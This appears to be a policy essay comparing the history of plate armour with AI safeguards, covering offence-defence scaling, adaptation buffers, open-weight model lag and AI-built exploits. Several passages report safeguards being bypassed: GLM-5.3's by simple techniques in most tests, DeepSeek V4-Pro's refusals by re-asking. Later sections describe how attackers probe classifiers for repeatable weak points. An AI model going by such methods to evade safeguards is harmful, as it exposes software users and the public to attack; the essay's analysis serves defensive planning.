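### Why more effort can help the attacker first

The balance between attack and defence can shift just because both sides invest more, even if neither gets a better weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, analyse this with a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected success from how much each side invests. Investment can be measured in money, soldiers or hours of work.

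The balance between attack and defence may change with the scale of spending, though earlier writers often reduced it to a single ratio. If $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, that ratio is three to one, but it may not hold for $6 million against $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, while a wall along the whole border costs twice as much and is far more than twice as effective. France left the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, unfinished along the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

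Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. An attacker and the program's maintainers search separately. The attacker can use a flaw only if the maintainers have missed it, so the number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the maintainers miss.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the maintainers miss | Usable flaws, on average |
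|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they usually find different ones, so extra searching helps the attacker. Beyond five units, the maintainers find most of the flaws, and the attacker increasingly finds ones the maintainers already know about.

A head start matters a great deal in this model. If the maintainers get better tools first and search with nine units of effort while the attacker still searches with one, the attacker can expect 0.1 usable flaws. If the attacker gets the tools first, it can expect 8.1.

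The model is simple, and its assumptions err in different directions. It treats the two searches as independent, but AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the maintainers. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the maintainers find it. That last assumption is optimistic, since maintainers left the PHP bugs unfixed for two years.

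In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a jump in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. People are evidently searching for flaws more, but we would need to know how many flaws remain to tell whether software has passed the point at which more searching favours defence.

### Why armour never reached the second stage

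Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern of attack first and defence later only under certain conditions. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. A defender who spends enough must be able to fully protect every point, while lower spending must leave some points exposed. The attack as a whole must also fail if it is stopped at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, four per cent of the missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many missiles get through. The ship could prevent this only by firing enough interceptors to block every path to it, but by then they would be getting in each other's way.

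Plate armour had a similar problem, because a suit musket-proof all over would have been far above the weight ceiling. No amount of money could buy complete protection, so armour never reached the stage where further investment favours the defender.

AI safeguards vary in how completely they can cover possible attacks. A formal proof covers every input within its stated conditions. A chatbot's classifier has to handle any request a person can put into words, in any language or disguise, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Better classifiers may still make an attack too difficult for most people, but developers have no clear point at which they could call the coverage complete.

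### Whether the balance changes much at all

Some optimists argue from history that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes for long. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per head varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.

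One possible reason earlier technologies did not upset the balance between attack and defence is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold the land he takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes every attacker more vulnerable. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it differs from those earlier technologies.

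One objection is that war deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance, which concerns a particular pair of opponents and a particular aim, such as taking a province. Strong defences can increase deaths by making wars longer, as happened in the First World War. Deaths also depend on how many losses a country will accept before it makes peace. The decline of plate armour would not show up in these figures, because it changed what soldiers wore far more clearly than it changed how many people died.

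The evidence from computing has a different weakness, because people put valuable things online only once they think they can protect them. During the Second World War, teams of specialists could read messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine. Today anyone can download encryption that no government is known to be able to break directly. Without such encryption, far less business would have moved online, and hackers might still threaten about the same small share of it. So the balance in encryption shifted greatly in the defenders' favour without showing up in the share of business lost to hackers.

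War deaths can also swing dangerously around a stable average. The usual graph has a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold rise looks modest. Defences that catch up a generation later don't help a people already destroyed by a better-armed neighbour. Critics sometimes add that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600, but this trend is hard to establish because very large wars are so rare.

The optimists are right that new technology does not automatically favour attack. But they have much weaker evidence about how long a temporary imbalance between attack and defence lasts, and a safeguard can fail during one.

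### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, treats this as a problem of timing. The first model with a dangerous ability is usually expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls rapidly. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with huge computing centres, but it has to watch more people every year to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, away from criminals.

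Toner calls the interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when the ability is widely available. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power and water operators improve their security or by expanding the screening of DNA orders. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and testers can do so by recognising a dangerous ability sooner.

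Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The second case would leave hardly any buffer, because the models would have spread before anyone knew what they could do.

Preparation of this kind is part of adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. Such preparation can still work after a model's safeguards have failed.

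### How far behind open-weight models are

Most attempts to measure the buffer end it at the release of an open-weight model, because the developer can no longer withdraw the ability after that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI lists its own similar estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give estimates for hacking in particular.

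| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how differently their makers measured the lag, but they show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released in 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

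The lag also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

A single figure for how far one model lags behind others can hide differences between tasks. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short hacking exercises. On a simulated network of about 20 company machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

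### What happened after Mythos

One buffer has fairly clear dates. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help.

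Just Security reports that the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations, and that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. The participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. How much that helps depends on how many such flaws the software has in total, since 10,000 would be about 90% of them if there were 11,000, but only 1% if there were a million.

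In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits. The buffer had lasted four to five months. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the new model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution.

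The buffer may have been longer for the most difficult attacks. Two models can both build complete exploits and still differ in how often they succeed. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed models. Since it was released in August, that would put it level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

### When the replacement comes too late

A defence leaves a gap when replacing it takes longer than the buffer. Suppose a hospital began replacing its outdated network equipment on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that the work takes a year, which is a reasonable assumption. GLM-5.3 arrived four to five months after the announcement, so the hospital would spend the remaining seven or eight months exposed to attackers who could use that model.

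The same comparison can be made over days for a single software flaw. Mozilla often publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before it sends users the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given this public code and up to 48 hours to build an attack, succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to give the attacker files from the user's computer.

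Firefox now releases updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix at a random time in the week and an attacker needs the full 48 hours to build an attack, the attack will be ready before the update for five fixes in seven. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the model's fastest time, the attack will be ready first for 13 fixes in 14. Mozilla could close the gap by keeping each fix private until the update is ready. Daily updates would narrow the gap, but a 12-hour attack would still be ready first for half the fixes.

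Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but only after more than $100,000 of preparatory research. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on another flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, so future attacks should be harder. Ament and colleagues spent about as much trying to attack Google's Chrome browser and failed, but they do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

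### The armour case, condition by condition

The history of plate armour is a useful guide to AI safeguards only where similar conditions apply. The table compares seven of them.

| Condition in the armour case | Does it hold for AI safeguards? |
|---|---|
| A fixed ceiling limited the defence's burden | Partly |
| Makers could test the defence before use | Partly |
| Defenders adopted the new technology | Holds |
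| Nobody could withhold the new technology | Partly, once the buffer ends |
| The new technology took decades to spread | Fails |
| Attackers could seldom aim at a weak point | Fails |
| Occasional failure was tolerable | Partly, but not for mass harm |

### Burden and testing

Armourers could not increase the weight a soldier could carry, but developers can reduce the computing that a classifier needs, as Anthropic did. Wrong refusals are harder to reduce because a classifier, unlike a breastplate, has to let some things through. It has to allow a security engineer's questions and block a criminal's, which may be worded identically.

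*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* makes this point about hacking, where the skill of finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Even a classifier that understood every request perfectly would not know what the user intended to do. Developers can partly solve this by checking who the user is. OpenAI does so through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which, like Glasswing, gives defenders access to powerful models. For anonymous users, though, there is still something like a limit to how much filtering can help, because stricter filters eventually drive away honest users.

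Testing before use also applies only in part to AI safeguards. When AISI tests a closed model before release, a pass covers only the attacks the testers tried, like a proof mark on armour. A developer who learns of a weakness can still repair the model or delay its release.

With open-weight models, outside testing may come too late. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only once its weights were public, and a published model cannot be recalled the way an armourer could scrap a plate that failed. AISI's testers also found few safeguards to test. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary US government framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models does not yet cover open ones.

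### Adopting and withholding the technology

Defenders have taken up AI as readily as armoured horsemen took up the pistol. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

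Both may be right about different defenders. A technology company can start using a new tool within hours, whereas most hospitals depend on suppliers and old equipment. Access to the tools also matters. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to the restricted approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. The company promised to audit selected open-source projects, which would help those projects, but the same release gave the model to attackers everywhere.

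Adopting the pistol kept heavy cavalry useful for a time but did not save their armour. Similarly, an organisation that uses AI to find and repair its own flaws may become safer without making any chatbot's refusals harder to get round. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are making predictions about the safeguard or about the people it protects.

No ruler could have kept the musket from his enemies, because gunsmiths in many countries could make one. AI is different at first because only a few companies can build the most advanced models. Uren (June 2026) suggested in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep these models' hacking abilities from malicious users. This was slightly premature. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model for hacking, was still significantly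 less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 arrived about two months after Uren wrote.

Withholding a technology can last only if the technology requires something that stays scarce, as nuclear weapons show. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Computing chips are a similar bottleneck for building the most advanced models, but much less of one for matching last year's models.

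### Copying and searching

The musket took about half a century to spread through much of Europe, and every gun needed iron, a skilled maker and a man trained to use it. An open-weight model spreads as fast as people can download it and costs little to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models they came closest to matching. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best performance from a year or less earlier.

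Fast copying can help the defence too. When a company improves the classifier on a model it runs itself, every user gets the new version at once, whereas the best reinforcing breastplates never reached ordinary soldiers. Downloaded models, and software that each owner has to update, do not have this advantage.

Muskets were too inaccurate to aim at a weak point, so a thin plate near the armpit was often a tolerable risk, but people attacking an AI safeguard can search for its weak points. Suppose a breastplate and a classifier each stop 999 attempts in 1,000. Each musket ball has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, however many came before it. Someone attacking the classifier would need about 1,000 tries on average to succeed once, but might then be able to repeat the successful attack until the developer notices.

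The attacker can also pass the method on to others, because every user of an AI model faces the same classifier. Hand-made breastplates differed, so finding the weak spot in one helped little with the next. Developers can make the search harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying forbidden requests, but someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account to close and can keep testing it without anyone knowing.

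### How many failures are tolerable

An army can accept some pierced breastplates because its losses rise in proportion to the failures. Suppose that musket balls hit 1,000 soldiers on the breastplate. If the armour stops 95 per cent of the balls instead of 90 per cent, the number of men wounded or killed falls from 100 to 50. The commander can also learn from the failures and order thicker plates for the next campaign.

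Many AI safeguards protect against harms of this sort. If a filter stops most fraudulent emails, fewer people lose money, and insurance or compensation can repair some of the damage. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags and speed limits made driving safer without preventing every crash.

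A safeguard against mass harm is different because a single failure could cause most of the damage. Suppose that 1,000 capable people a year try to get help with a biological weapon, and that any one success would lead to a catastrophe. Blocking 95 per cent of them instead of 90 would barely reduce the risk, because at least one person is practically certain to succeed either way. Even if the safeguard blocks 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case sets a target of keeping the yearly risk below one in ten million. To meet it, each person's chance of success would have to be below one in ten billion.

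A classifier is only one of several barriers, because someone who gets an answer from an AI model still has to make the weapon. Suppose that DNA screening stops nine in ten of the people who get past a safeguard that blocks 99.9 per cent, and that nine in ten of those who remain fail in the laboratory. The yearly risk would then fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the barriers work independently. If the same AI model can write the instructions, disguise the DNA order and correct mistakes in the laboratory, one jump in capability could weaken all three barriers together.
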